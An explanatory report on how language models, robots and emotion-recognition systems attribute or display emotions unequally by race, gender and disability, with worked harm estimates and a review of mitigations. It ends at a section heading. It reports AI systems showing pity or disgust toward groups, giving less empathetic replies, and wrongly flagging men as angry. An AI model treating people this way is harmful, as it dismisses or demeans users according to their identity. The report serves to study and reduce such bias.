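Mistral chose disgust or fear as the robot's expression toward five groups, and four of them also had a probability of at least 0.5 for high security risk. For GPT-3.5, sadness went with low trust for three of the five groups. In a factory, a robot that looked sorry for a blind colleague might also give less weight to that colleague's instructions.

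A model can choose a friendly expression for people it treats unfairly, though. Mistral gave the same high probability of being a security risk to 13 other descriptions, including Black, Nigerian, Romani and deaf people and trans women, but chose happiness or surprise for all of them. Testing a robot's expressions therefore can't replace testing its other decisions.

### Why pity can do harm

Azeem and colleagues count disgust as harmful because it is linked to dehumanisation, and fear of Arab people as harmful because it matches a stereotype of them as dangerous. Pity and sadness are less obviously harmful, since both can come from kindness. The researchers cite work in which disabled people describe pity as a microaggression, a small everyday slight that treats them as lesser.

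Disabled people's accounts support this. In *Experiences of spinal cord injury patients admitted to the rehabilitation unit*, a study from Namibia, a 40-year-old man said that "the look of pity in people's eyes" made him not want to be outside. A 45-year-old woman in *Transitioning to a life with disability in rural South Africa* had to explain the cause of her disability to everyone who helped her. She said their pity was "like I am paying for the help". A robot that looked sad each time it carried her bags could make that feeling worse.

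Research on other conditions suggests why a sympathetic look can feel insulting. Adolescents in *I'm not being rude, I'd want somebody normal* pitied classmates with Tourette's syndrome, which causes involuntary movements and sounds. They saw these classmates as fragile and powerless, much as parents might see small children. Pity can also depend on the disabled person's gratitude. *How adults with cerebral palsy successfully confront and cope with ableism* cites research in which pity turned into hostility when disabled people declined help.

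A robot that looks sad when it meets a disabled person, for no other reason, can also imply that something must be wrong with their life. *'Disabled joy is resistance'* describes interviews with 35 disabled young people and their parents, in which a frequent complaint was that others made the same assumption by asking, "What's wrong with you?"

These accounts describe looks from other people. A sad face on a screen might hurt less because no person is behind it, or more because a company chose to put it there. None of the studies described here measured how disabled people respond to a robot that displays pity, so the researchers' classification is an inference from encounters between people, though a reasonable one.

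### When a sad face is appropriate

Azeem and colleagues think robots should sometimes treat people differently. They note that personal characteristics matter for many robot tasks, and that giving a toddler and an adult the same amount of food would be unfair. When a robot chooses an expression, however, what has just happened usually matters more than who the person is. A blind man who says his brother has died may welcome a sad face, and a cheerful one would be cruel.

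The study's prompt described no event, so the sadness could only come from the description of the person. This makes the test clear but also limits it, since a robot that smiled at everyone, including bereaved people, would pass.

A better test would include events and compare different people in the same event. For example, a tester could describe 50 happy events and 50 sad ones, first for a sighted person and then for a blind person.

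| | Sighted person | Blind person |
|---|---|---|
| Sad face after a sad event | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Sad face after a happy event | 2 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Sad face overall | 47 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

The overall figures suggest a moderate difference in how often the robot looks sad towards the blind person and the sighted person. Separate figures for good and bad news show that it responds equally well to both people's bad news, but looks sad after 30 per cent of the blind person's happy events and only 4 per cent of the sighted person's. A developer who corrected the overall gap by making the robot less sad towards blind people in general could worsen its response to their bad news.

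For events whose meaning depends on a disability, such as a broken lift, the tester should ask disabled people which expression they would want.

### Two old models and an artificial choice

The study is good evidence of what its two models associated with certain words, but weaker evidence of how a robot would behave today. Both models were small or ageing when the paper appeared in 2024. OpenAI has since withdrawn access to the version of GPT-3.5 that the study used, so researchers can now repeat only the half of the experiment that used Mistral, whose weights are public.

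The prompt for facial expressions also does not mention a robot. The trust prompt begins "I am a collaborative manufacturing robot", but the expression prompt could be a line from a novel or a diary. A model trained to continue text may predict what a human narrator, possibly a prejudiced one, would feel. Designers of a real robot would normally tell the model that it controls a robot and should be supportive. Those instructions might remove the disgust, but they might also encourage pity.

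Forcing the model to choose from a list also distorts the results, because four of the six original options are negative and none means "friendly", "interested" or "concerned". A model that would have described a warm, attentive look had to pick something else. The researchers also did not ask anyone to look at a face, and a label doesn't determine how the face will look. "Sadness" might be a slight droop of the eyelids on one robot and include tears on another.

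Stating a person's identity in the prompt is artificial, but it could happen in use, for example if a colleague told the robot to take an order from "the Chinese customer". Azeem and colleagues warn that software that guesses nationality from camera images might classify a Black British person as Nigerian or Jamaican, and a robot that reacts to nationality would then be reacting to race. They expect similar biases when the robot learns a person's identity incidentally or visually, but did not test this.

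They also tried combinations such as "Black autistic ADHD man", but report those results only for predicted room cleanliness and security risk, not for the expression a robot would show the person.

### How language models choose faces in working robots

More recent systems base the robot's expression on the conversation, which solves some of these problems but creates others. *Xpress* (Antony, Stiber and Huang, 2025) used language models to control an animated robot face and ran two user studies, each analyzing data from 15 participants.

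In the first test, GPT-4 divided children's stories into segments, described a suitable face for each and wrote the code to animate it. Participants said the face suited the story 72 per cent of the time on average. Preparing a 500-word story took about seven minutes, so the researchers simplified the system for live conversation. They had the model create faces in advance for 13 emotions, including "concern" and "neutral", each at low and high intensity.

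In the second study, the robot asked participants about their day. As each participant spoke, GPT-4o mini received the words in groups of five and either picked a new expression or kept the current one. When the participant finished, GPT-4o wrote a reply and picked an expression for it. Participants judged the face appropriate 75 per cent of the time on average, but individual answers varied widely.

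A list of emotion labels can miss some of what they complained about. One participant said the robot seemed "sad but not empathetic" when the subject was depressing. Another thought it showed too much emotion about what they had eaten. A fair test should record the strength and timing of an expression as well as its label. For example, a robot might show concern to both a blind person and a sighted person, but show it far more intensely to the blind person.

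A robot that reacts to five words at a time could show the wrong emotion when someone mentions a disability. If a woman says, "Because I'm blind, my sister swam next to me yesterday," the first five words are "Because I'm blind, my sister", and a model that associates blindness with sadness could make the robot look sad before she mentions swimming. The robot might be smiling by the end of the sentence, so a tester who checked only the final expression would miss the sad one. Antony and colleagues do not report such a case. They warn that bias in language models could lead to harmful robot behaviour, but they did not compare expressions by participants' race, gender or disability, and groups of 15 would be too small for that.

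The participants were also mostly young adults. Neither study compared its robot with one that showed random or fixed expressions, so it's hard to tell how much of the 72 or 75 per cent came from the model's choices. A robot that smiled throughout a cheerful conversation might have scored well too.

### Evidence from newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the facial expression test with the leading models of late 2026, or to have measured whether a physical robot controlled by one of them shows different emotions to different groups. The closest recent study, *Encoding Inequity* (2025), examined how demographic labels affect the way language models describe a caregiving robot's behaviour, speech and responsibilities. Pity could easily arise in caregiving, but the models described the robot's behaviour and did not choose its expression.

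*LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (September 2026) gives a more direct sign that descriptions of disability still affect newer models' decisions. The benchmark tested whether language models would stop a vehicle for different pedestrians. Every model stopped less often for "paralysed" people, the only description for which both models in the robot study had produced a negative expression. Qwen-3 had a median stopping rate of about 70 per cent but stopped for paralysed people only 10 per cent of the time. Llama-3.1 stopped 95 per cent of the time for paralysed people and at least 99.6 per cent of the time for every other disability description.

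The result doesn't show that these models would display pity. "Paralysed pedestrian" is also an unusual phrase, and it might lead a model to predict that the person isn't about to cross. The gap in Qwen-3 is still large enough to justify including "paralysed" in any new test of expressions.

*Designing Social Robots for Inclusive Child Wellbeing Assessment* (2026) recommends testing a robot's language model before and during use, including for combinations of disability, age, nationality and religion. To apply this to a robot's face, a tester could run the robot's actual instructions with the same happy, sad and ordinary events for each person, and vary how the robot receives information about the person's identity. Many current models do not provide the probability of each option, so the tester would repeat every prompt and count how often each expression appears. The tester should then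 show recordings of the faces to people from the groups concerned, who can judge whether a look labelled "concern" comes across as pity.

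## Estimating the harm when a system acts on its guess

A wrong emotion label does little practical harm until a system acts on it. The same error can then cause one person to lose their service and another to get a refund. To estimate the harm, a tester has to convert error rates into numbers of people and work out what happens to each of them.

### From error rates to people

Suppose a company builds a customer service assistant on Llama2-13b and uses it to detect anger. When Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues compared this model's answers with the ISEAR self-reports, its precision for anger was 51 per cent for men and 81 per cent for women, and its recall was 93 per cent for men and 49 per cent for women. Calculating a false-alarm rate also requires the share of people who are angry. ISEAR asked about seven emotions, so this example assumes that one in seven men and one in seven women are angry.

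Write b for that share, r for recall and q for precision. The assistant correctly flags r × b of all users. They make up a share q of everyone it flags, so it wrongly flags r × b × (1 − q) / q. Dividing by the share of users who are not angry gives

false-alarm rate = r × b × (1 − q) / (q × (1 − b))

The result is 14.9 per cent for men and 1.9 per cent for women. The table shows what this means for 1,000 users of each gender.

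| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Angry and flagged | 133 | 70 |
| Angry but missed | 10 | 73 |
| Not angry but flagged | 128 | 16 |
| Not angry and not flagged | 729 | 841 |

Who is harmed depends on what the assistant does when it flags a user as angry. If it sends a calming message, 128 men who were worried, embarrassed or even pleased are told that the company understands their anger, while 73 angry women get the standard reply. If it passes flagged users to a supervisor who can offer refunds, a false alarm benefits the user, and 261 men but only 86 women reach the supervisor, although both groups are equally angry. If it ends the conversation, the same 261 men lose their service, including 128 who were not angry, and the angry women it missed are better off.

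When both errors do harm, which group is harmed more depends on how harmful each error is. If a false alarm does F units of harm and a missed case does M, the total is 128F + 10M for men and 16F + 73M for women. Women bear more harm when M is more than about 1.8 times F, and men do when it is less. The company and its users may put very different values on F and M.

### What the example assumes

The largest assumption is that an assistant would have the same error rates as a model in an emotion attribution test. The assistant has to judge a customer's mood from a message and may not know the customer's gender. If it could tell the gender of only half its users and treated the rest alike, the 13-point gap in false alarms would shrink to 6.5 points. The survey respondents who were not angry were recalling other strong feelings, such as fear, guilt or joy, so routine questions about a delivery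 might cause fewer false alarms. The study's text and table also differ on which persona prompt produced the figures, and the model tested, Llama2-13b, is old.

The result also changes with the base rate, the share of users who are angry. The next table varies that share and keeps recall and the false-alarm rates fixed.

| Share of users who are angry | Wrongly flagged, men / women | Angry but missed, men / women | Precision, men / women |
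|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 147 / 19 | 1 / 5 | 6% / 21% |
| 14.3% (one in seven) | 128 / 16 | 10 / 73 | 51% / 81% |
| 40% | 89 / 11 | 28 / 204 | 81% / 94% |

When anger is rare, nearly all the errors are false alarms, and most of them affect men. When anger is common, as it might be on a complaints line, the angry women the assistant misses outnumber the men it wrongly flags. A company could test its software on a complaints line, find that four in five flagged men are angry, and then install it on a general enquiries line where about one in seventeen flagged men are.

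An assistant may also check every message. If its errors were independent, a man who never became angry would have a 55 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in five messages, compared with 9 per cent for a woman. Errors probably repeat for the same person, which would lower both figures. The calculation also leaves out any effect of the first false alarm on what the user writes next.

### When the reaction seems to confirm the guess

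A man who is not angry might ask an assistant twice why his parcel is late. The assistant labels him angry and replies that it understands his frustration but needs him to stay respectful. This reply makes him angry, and he writes back that he has been perfectly respectful and would like an answer. The assistant labels him angry again, this time correctly.

This kind of loop can make a system look more accurate than it is. Suppose the reply angers 30 per cent of the people wrongly flagged. In the main example, that adds 38 angry men and 5 angry women. Someone who read the complete transcripts would find anger in 171 of the 261 flagged men, so precision would seem to be 66 per cent instead of 51. They would also find anger in 18 per cent of all the men and 15 per cent of all the women. The assistant would have created that difference, and a developer who retrained it on the transcripts would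 teach it that men are angrier.

The best evidence for such a loop comes from research on people. Snyder and Swann (1978), in *Behavioral Confirmation in Social Interaction*, put 108 male students into groups of three. One student, the perceiver, played a reaction-time game against another, the target, and they took turns to distract each other with noise at one of six levels. Beforehand, the perceiver read a fake questionnaire that made the target seem either cruel and aggressive or kind and cooperative. Of the perceivers who expected a hostile opponent, 61.1 per cent used loud noise on average, compared with 27.7 per cent of the others. The supposedly hostile targets responded with louder noise too, averaging about level 4.0, compared with 3.1 for the other targets. Perceivers then rated the supposedly hostile targets as more aggressive by nature, although the questionnaire may partly explain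 this.

Each target then played the third student, who knew nothing about him. If the researchers had encouraged targets to see their choices as reflecting their own personality, those once labelled hostile were still louder (4.30 against 2.70). The label no longer had a reliable effect on targets encouraged to see their choices as a response to the opponent. One bad encounter can therefore affect the next, but whether it does may depend on how people explain their own behaviour.

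In *Nonconscious Behavioral Confirmation Processes*, Chen and Bargh (1997) activated a stereotype of African Americans in participants with images or words shown too briefly to notice. Both the participants and outside judges then rated the participants' partners as more hostile than partners in a control group. Researchers have struggled to replicate many experiments that use such hidden cues, so this result is weaker evidence.

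Acting on a guess can also produce the opposite of the expected behavior. Tong and Walther (2015) describe research on "behavioral disconfirmation", in which people who expect an unpleasant partner are especially friendly, and the partner is friendly in return. A calming message might have this effect. The error would then be hard to detect, because the company could count a man who was never angry as someone its assistant had calmed.

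In *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018), a system gave 64 participants feedback based on the electrical conductance of their skin. It described the readings as "stressed" or "alert and engaged", or gave no description. The descriptions significantly changed how participants judged their own emotions. Some trusted the system over their own judgment because they believed it had information they lacked. If labels of anger have the same effect, asking users how they feel after they have seen the label will make the system look more accurate than it is.

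People who work with a biased system may also adopt its bias. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each set was more sad or more happy on average. Half the sets were sadder, but participants chose "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose it 65 per cent of the time. When new participants saw the network's answers after giving their own, their share of "more sad" answers rose from 49.9 to 56.3 per cent. Seeing other people's answers did not amplify the bias.

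Noisy training labels made the network's bias much worse. The network reproduced a 3-point bias added to accurate labels, but when the same bias was added to random labels, it classified every set as sad. Emotion labels are often noisy, so small biases among annotators could grow in a similar way. But the experiment did not compare faces by race or gender.

| Step in the loop | Shown between people | Shown with an AI system |
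|---|---|---|
| An expectation of hostility leads to harsher treatment | Yes | Not for a wrong guess about a user's anger |
| Harsher treatment makes the other person hostile | Yes | Not in these experiments |
| The observer takes the hostility as the person's nature | Probably | Not in these experiments |
| People accept a label for their own feelings | Not tested here | Yes, for stress |
| Observers learn a system's bias | No amplification between people | Yes, for sad and happy faces |

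No published experiment appears to have tested how an AI system's guess about a user's emotion affects the way it treats that user, and how users from different groups then react. A tester could recruit people who report that they are not angry and randomly assign them to an assistant that treats them as angry or one that does not. Raters who see only the users' messages could then judge whether the users became angrier, and whether the effect was larger in some groups.

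### Emotional support and mental health

Researchers have studied unequal treatment most closely in emotional support. Gabriel, Puri and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Relate*, collected posts from 26 mental health forums on Reddit. GPT-4 guessed the writers' race and wrote replies, which classifiers scored for empathy. Replies to writers it guessed were Black scored at least 2 per cent lower than replies to the comparison groups, and up to 13 or 15 per cent lower (the paper gives both figures). Replies to writers it guessed were Asian scored 5 to 17 per cent lower.

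These writers had different problems, so race may not explain the gap, and only 47 of the posts came from writers the model guessed were White. In a matched test, the researchers added race and gender cues to 11 posts that had revealed neither. GPT-4's average empathy score ranged from 0.47 to 0.55 with these cues, compared with 0.53 for the original posts. Scores for replies by paid human volunteers varied more, from 0.34 to 0.54. The study gives good evidence that some writers received less empathetic replies, but weak evidence that race was the cause.

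In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (November 2026) ran a larger matched test. They added a sentence such as "I'm Black" or "I'm White" to 1,307 social media posts about distress, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, and sent them to six models. Each model's rates of recognising suicide risk and mentioning crisis services differed by less than 2 percentage points between marginalised and majority identities.

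The models' explanations of the distress differed more. On one set of posts, Gemini-3.8-Flash attributed the distress to the writer's identity in 4.6 per cent of replies to marginalised writers and 0.5 per cent of replies to majority writers, although no post had made that connection. On another set, the figures were 8.7 and 0.3 per cent. In one pair of replies, a model mentioned "financial worries" to a White writer but "your immigration status" instead to an immigrant.

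Immigrants fared worst in two ways. Gemini's replies attributed their distress to their identity in 14 per cent of cases on one set and 34 per cent on the other. Yet across the models, fewer than 3 per cent of immigrants and of disabled writers received a resource specific to their identity, compared with 15 to 28 per cent of LGBTQ+ writers.

The added sentence may exaggerate the effect, because someone who opens a plea for help with "I'm an immigrant" could be hinting that this is relevant. But at most 1.4 per cent of replies gave being a student or a teacher as the cause, so the models were not simply using whatever the writer mentioned first. An unsupported explanation can also turn out to be true. The harm arises when it replaces what the person said, but the study did not ask users how they felt about the replies.

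In other tests, the result can depend on who does the scoring. In *The Biased Oracle* (2025), human raters from the research team found less emotional warmth in GPT-4o's medical replies to African women than to European women, but GPT's and Claude's scores for the two groups did not differ significantly. *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (2025) found uneven empathy in four models across 315 combinations of age, culture and gender. *The Pursuit of Empathy* (2025) compared how raters of different races scored replies about post-traumatic stress. Non-White participants gave Claude Sonnet 3.5 an average of 3.81 for empathy and White participants gave it 3.53, but the difference was not significant.

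### Robots, companions and voice assistants

There is much less evidence from social robots. According to Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings*, the roboticist Ayanna Howard uses robots to teach social behaviour to autistic children. When a modified version of Microsoft's expression software detects an "angry" face, the robot changes its movements to calm the situation. Howard argues that such labels are useful because they are right more often than chance. The article gives no figures for the children, and expression software may work less well for autistic people.

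No published study appears to have measured whether a care or teaching robot that infers people's feelings then treats them differently by race, gender or disability. The nearest evidence is the test of displayed pity, which did not involve inferring the person's feelings.

Some evidence on companions comes from Robert, a chatbot in public use that sometimes comments without being prompted. *Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (2025) examined how people in China responded to it. Automated scoring often rated Robert's comments as positive, but users took some of them as sarcastic. Small mismatches in tone could change how people interpreted a reply. The study was observational, so it cannot show how the same users would have reacted to a different tone. But it suggests that developers should not use a sentiment score to check whether a reply comforted someone.

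Voice assistants may treat people unequally without inferring an emotion. Some models gave less helpful replies to speakers with Eastern European accents when the words were the same, but the test did not show whether the models inferred that the speakers were angry, sad or just foreign.

### Drivers, workers and applicants

The clearest figures on monitoring concern tiredness rather than emotion. ALFIE's *Who does drowsiness detection protect?* reports a test of six systems that look for signs of drowsiness in a driver's face. The test used about 2,000 images, half of them showing drowsy drivers, from three public datasets. In every system, the F1 scores for the best-served and worst-served ethnic groups differed by 27 to 42 points out of 100. African and Middle Eastern drivers were most often among the worst served.

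One system missed 31 per cent of drowsy women and 15 per cent of drowsy men, so among 1,000 drowsy drivers of each gender, 310 women and 150 men would get no warning. The system's overall accuracy did not reveal this difference. Two other systems seemed fair only because they were close to guessing for everyone. These are laboratory results from five publicly available models and one of the researchers' own, so they do not show how many accidents any car on sale would fail to prevent.

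In a study described in Scientific American, Carsten Schwemmer and colleagues ran portraits of members of the US Congress through commercial image software. The researchers judged that 86 per cent of the men and 91 per cent of the women were smiling. Google Cloud Vision labelled more than 90 per cent of the women as smiling but less than 25 per cent of the men. If an interview tool used that label to reward friendliness in job applicants, more than 61 of every 100 men would get no credit for a smile that human observers could see.

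Employers have used software of this kind to rank real applicants. Airtame, a company with about 100 employees, adopted a system from Retorio that turned the face, voice and words in short video answers into a personality profile. Its head of personnel said that several recent hires in sales had performed in line with their scores. That is weak evidence, because nobody knows how the applicants with low scores would have performed. Retorio says it has filtered out various biases, according to Scientific American, but the article gives no error rates by race, gender or disability.

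Real Life's *More Than a Feeling* mentions "aggression detectors" that analyse children's voices in schools. A false alarm could lead an adult to confront a child who was only excited. EU law now bans most emotion inference in schools and workplaces, but such bans do not show how often these systems caused harm in places that used them.

### What adaptation can offer

Responding to a person's mood can help them. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), a warmer language model reduced users' frustration by about 0.7 points, one that showed more understanding of their perspective by about 0.6, and a more competent one by about 2. So an assistant that finds an angry customer's missing parcel will probably help more than one that only sympathises.

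UCLA Anderson Review describes a working paper in which Hanqiu Li and Margaret Shih found that a bot could ease tension at work by validating people's feelings. Gabriel and colleagues also had two clinical psychologists compare GPT-4's replies with those of other Reddit users. On a scale from 0 to 2 for emotional warmth, GPT-4's replies averaged 0.86 and 1.11, and the human replies averaged 0.23 and 0.50. But one of the psychologists found GPT-4 too direct.

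These results support warmth more than emotion detection, since an assistant can be kind to everyone or respond to feelings that users state themselves. Whether detection adds anything depends on its errors. Suppose that a calming message benefits an angry user by B and harms anyone else who receives it by C. With one user in seven angry, the earlier example gives a net benefit of 133B − 128C for 1,000 men and 70B − 16C for 1,000 women. If B and C are equal, the men gain only 5B in total, while the women gain 54B. If only 1 per cent of users are angry, B has to be more than about 16 times C for the men to gain overall.

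Ignoring a person's situation can also lead to a bad reply. If a woman writes that colleagues keep mocking her accent, general advice about stress at work does not address the mockery. Goel and colleagues accept that discrimination contributes to distress in marginalised groups, and cite clinical guidance that recommends asking people for their own explanation. Some participants in *SENSE-7* (2025), a study of how users perceive empathy in chatbots, said that empathy could mean asking a follow-up question instead of acting on an assumption. A question can still be intrusive, but it lets the user correct the guess before the system acts on it.

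### Affective injustice

Some philosophers argue that misjudging people's anger can wrong them even when they lose nothing else. This is one form of affective injustice, an injustice that concerns people's emotions. Amia Srinivasan, who helped to establish the term, describes the conflict people face when they have good reason to be angry about their treatment but showing their anger would make their situation worse.

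Anger usually includes a complaint that someone has done wrong, so treating it as another emotion can remove the complaint. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues associate anger with a desire for justice, and sadness with seeing oneself as helpless. When they gave Llama2-13b the event "When I was insulted by a man" and asked for an explanation, the model named anger for a man but hurt for a woman. An assistant that assumed the woman was hurt might comfort her and never discuss what the man had done.

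When a system wrongly perceives anger, it can also divert attention from a person's complaint. Suppose a Black employee calmly reports that a manager has passed him over for promotion, and the company's AI assistant asks him to calm down. The conversation is now about his temper instead of the promotion. He may have met the same reaction from colleagues and officials, which would make the error more serious for him than for someone who encounters it once.

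Goel and colleagues describe a related wrong, "compassionate othering", in which a model's sympathetic reply attributes a person's troubles to the presumed hardships of their group. Even if the reply is kind, it replaces the writer's own account with the model's.

A company that chooses to act on emotion labels can be responsible for a pattern of dismissal that it had the means to measure, even if software has no attitude towards anyone and so cannot insult people as another person might. Some anger is unjustified, and declining to endorse it wrongs nobody, but an emotion label does not record whether the anger is justified. Researchers who interviewed Americans about anger questioned in the Los Angeles Review of Books whether an Amazon device could tell righteous indignation from being "hangry".

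Better accuracy would therefore not remove the problem. In the customer service example, the assistant correctly flags 133 angry men and 70 angry women. Even if it soothes them without dealing with their complaints, they will all still count as successes in the precision and recall figures.

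## Reducing the differences

A developer who finds that a model attributes different emotions to men and women usually starts with the prompt, because it is easy to change and doesn't require access to the model's internals. If that fails, the developer can retrain the model, correct its training data, edit its internal representations or change how the product uses the model's answers.

### Prompting and fine-tuning

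Herbert and colleagues compared the first two options on Mistral 7B, using their 1,000 captions. In one prompt, they added the sentence "Disregard any gender bias you have." In another, they gave the model two matched examples, in which a woman and a man each wipe their eyes and smile at a photograph and receive the same six labels. In a third, they asked for step-by-step reasoning before the answer and included a worked example, though only about a woman.

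They also fine-tuned the model, which means continuing its training on a small set of examples. They took 100 other captions, rewrote each for the other gender, and kept the labels that annotators had chosen for the original photograph. This should teach the model that changing the gender doesn't change the answer. Fine-tuning requires access to the model's weights but little computing power, since the experiments ran on a single consumer graphics card.

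The fine-tuning results come from a preprint and a workshop paper, which used different training settings. The last column is a new calculation, the sum of the chi-square values for all the emotions.

| Mistral 7B | Emotions with a significant gender difference | Labels per caption | Sum of chi-square values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 1 of 26 | 3.0 | 23 |
| Told to disregard gender bias | 1 of 26 | 3.2 | 19 |
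| Shown matched examples | 5 of 26 | 5.2 | 45 |
| Asked to reason step by step | 1 of 26 | 8.6 | 23 |
| Fine-tuned, preprint | 0 of 26 | 5.7 | 8 |
| Fine-tuned, workshop paper | 0 of 25 | 20.9 | 1 |

Herbert and colleagues conclude that only training, not prompting, reduced the bias. But the untreated model showed a significant difference on just one emotion, no more than chance would produce. With so little bias to remove, finding no significant differences after training is weak evidence that the training worked.

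The sums are more informative. In the preprint, fine-tuning lowered the sum from 23 to 8, so it probably made the answers for men and women more alike. The matched examples nearly doubled the sum. If the emotions were independent, chance would produce five or more significant results less than 1 per cent of the time, so the examples probably made the model worse. A stronger test of any remedy would start with a model that has a large difference, such as Llama2-70b, which attributed anger to men five times as often as to women.

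### Balancing and relabelling the training data

For software that learns from photographs, one obvious remedy is to train it on equal numbers of faces from each group. Fan, Xiao and Washington (2023), in *Addressing Racial Bias in Facial Emotion Recognition*, trained a classifier repeatedly, varying one race's share of the images from none to twice that of each other race. On a small collection of children's posed expressions, F1 scores for that race rose by an average of 27 points as the data approached balance. However, each run used only about five children of each other race, and some of the improvement likely came from starting the comparison with a classifier trained on no images of that race.

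Racial balance did not help on AffectNet, a large collection of everyday photographs from the web. With 3,500 images of each other race, F1 scores stayed at about 55 per cent whatever the mix, and the fairness measures stayed flat or fell. The researchers suggest that biased labels may be part of the reason, since only 12 people labelled AffectNet and most images had a single annotator. But the researchers did not measure this bias, and they relied on software to guess each person's race, so their experiment does not show why balance failed to help.

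Chen and Joo (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, measured annotators' bias directly. They used software to detect the muscle movements of a smile, after checking that it was about equally accurate for men and women. They then compared the labels annotators gave to men's and women's faces with the same movements. In ExpW, a collection of web photographs, annotators labelled 87 per cent of women's faces with raised cheeks and lip corners "happy", compared with 80 per cent of men's. In the web collections, annotators also labelled men "angry" more often than women with the same movements.

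They found no systematic racial bias in the "happy" labels, although the collections had too few non-White faces to settle the question. AffectNet was one of those collections, so this finding makes it less likely that biased labels explain Fan and colleagues' result.

A classifier trained on the original ExpW labels classified 39.2 per cent of women and 33.4 per cent of men as happy in a test set where the true figure was 36.3 per cent for both. Chen and Joo then changed some labels at random until men and women with the same facial movements were equally likely to have the label "happy". After training on these labels, the classifier classified 36.6 per cent of women and 36.0 per cent of men as happy.

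Random relabelling deliberately adds errors, so the researchers also developed a method that keeps the labels but trains the network to produce similar representations of faces with similar muscle movements. It reduced the gender gap from 5.9 points to 0.6 in one network and from 7.9 to 2.8 in a smaller one. Both methods depend on accurate measurements of muscle movement, which may be harder to obtain for people with facial palsy or Parkinson's disease.

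*Faces of Fairness* (2025) suggests "soft" labels, which preserve disagreement among annotators. If six of ten annotators call a face angry and four call it neutral, the model learns those proportions instead of just "angry". This prevents false certainty, but it would not correct a stereotype that most annotators share.

### Newer training methods

Developers often train chat models with reinforcement learning, in which a reward model scores replies and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that this step can increase bias. The study started with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on 10,000 conversations that did not mention people. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model more helpful but widened the differences between its replies to prompts that differed only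 in race or gender. This was partly because the reward model scored identical replies higher when the prompt mentioned a White person or a man.

Their most successful remedy in free-text replies compares the scores within a single prompt. Let x be a prompt about a woman, y a reply to it, and y′ a reply to the same prompt about a man. The method changes the gendered words in y′ to female ones, which gives τ(y′), and calculates

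gap = average score of y under x − average score of τ(y′) under x

If the reward model adds the same amount to the score of every reply under prompt x, that amount cancels out. Training penalises the square of the gap, both under x and under the prompt about a man. The researchers used only pairs in which race or gender should make no difference, so the method does not teach the model to ignore identity when it matters.

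Three language models acting as judges gave this method the highest scores for consistent advice, tone and assumptions about people's abilities. It also kept most of the gain in helpfulness. But every remedy tested only slowed the growth in bias. A model trained with a simpler method, to predict the same next words for both prompts, did well on multiple-choice tests but still added remarks about race or gender to its free-text replies. The study did not measure emotion, but an emotion test that checks only labels could miss similar bias in free-text replies.

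Speech needs a different approach because a recording carries identity and emotion in the same signal. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) adds a small network to an existing speech model to learn separate representations of the words, the speaker's voice and the expressive style. Training penalises overlap between them and uses equal numbers of recordings of each voice. On one collection of real emotional speech, the gender gap in recall fell from 4.4 to 1.8 points. The training data included parts of such collections, so the improvement could be smaller on unfamiliar recordings.

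This method also requires access to the model's internals, so Shamsaie and Modarressi could test two commercial voice models but not correct them. Using synthetic voices, they found that OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 identified styles such as "angry" or "cheerful" 6.2 percentage points more accurately in female voices than in male ones. The gap for Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live was 5.1 points. A single speech synthesiser produced all the voices, so how it rendered them could account for part of the difference.

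### Editing a model's internal representations

As a language model processes text, it represents it internally as long lists of numbers called activations. Activation steering changes them while the model is running:

h → h + αv

Here h is the list at one layer of the model, v is a direction associated with a behaviour, and α sets the strength of the change. Developers usually calculate v by subtracting the average activations for one set of examples from those for another. They can then adjust or remove the change without retraining the model.

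*Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested steering on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, calculating separate directions for acknowledging feelings, showing understanding and asking questions. Each direction increased the intended behaviour but often changed the others too. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering towards questions raised the question score by 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 2 and lowered the acknowledgement score by 0.23.

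The researchers then gave Llama different personas. It scored 0.105 points lower on acknowledging feelings as "a black person" than as "a person". Steering increased acknowledgement for both but did not close the gap. Across the three models, the empathy directions accounted for only about 3 per cent of the change in activations that personas caused. Ha and colleagues recommend against using a single direction to remove bias. Automated classifiers produced the scores, which therefore do not show whether a person would notice the difference.

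Other researchers target gender directly. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) finds a direction that represents gender inside the model, without using labelled examples, and uses it to reduce gender bias. *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* (2025) edits a few of the model's neurons, and warns that removing gender bias may harm overall performance.

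Steering a model to reduce bias can make its output incoherent. In a sample from *Activation Steering for Bias Mitigation* (2025), the steered model was asked to continue "Women are not suitable for" and wrote "recruiting Afghan, but a lot of men would be. Since 1998". The reply hardly makes sense, so it would not be an improvement even if it scored lower on bias. Developers who steer an emotion system should check that its answers are still accurate and coherent.

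### Removing identity cues

A product can also delete names, pronouns and group labels before the model sees a message. This works with any model and prevents the deleted words from affecting the answer, but the rest of the message can still suggest who wrote it. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) addresses this problem for descriptions of people.

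Writing style can also suggest gender. *It's How You Ask* (2026) proposes having another model rephrase a prompt to remove features associated with women's or men's writing, such as hedging. In a system that infers emotions, this could remove evidence of how the writer feels. Someone who writes "I think I may have made a mistake" might be hedging because they are anxious.

Deleting identity also does harm when identity is part of the event, as when colleagues mock a woman's accent. A developer could limit the deletion to events where identity is irrelevant, but the software would first have to determine which events those are, and its decisions could be biased too.

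### Showing uncertainty and declining to answer

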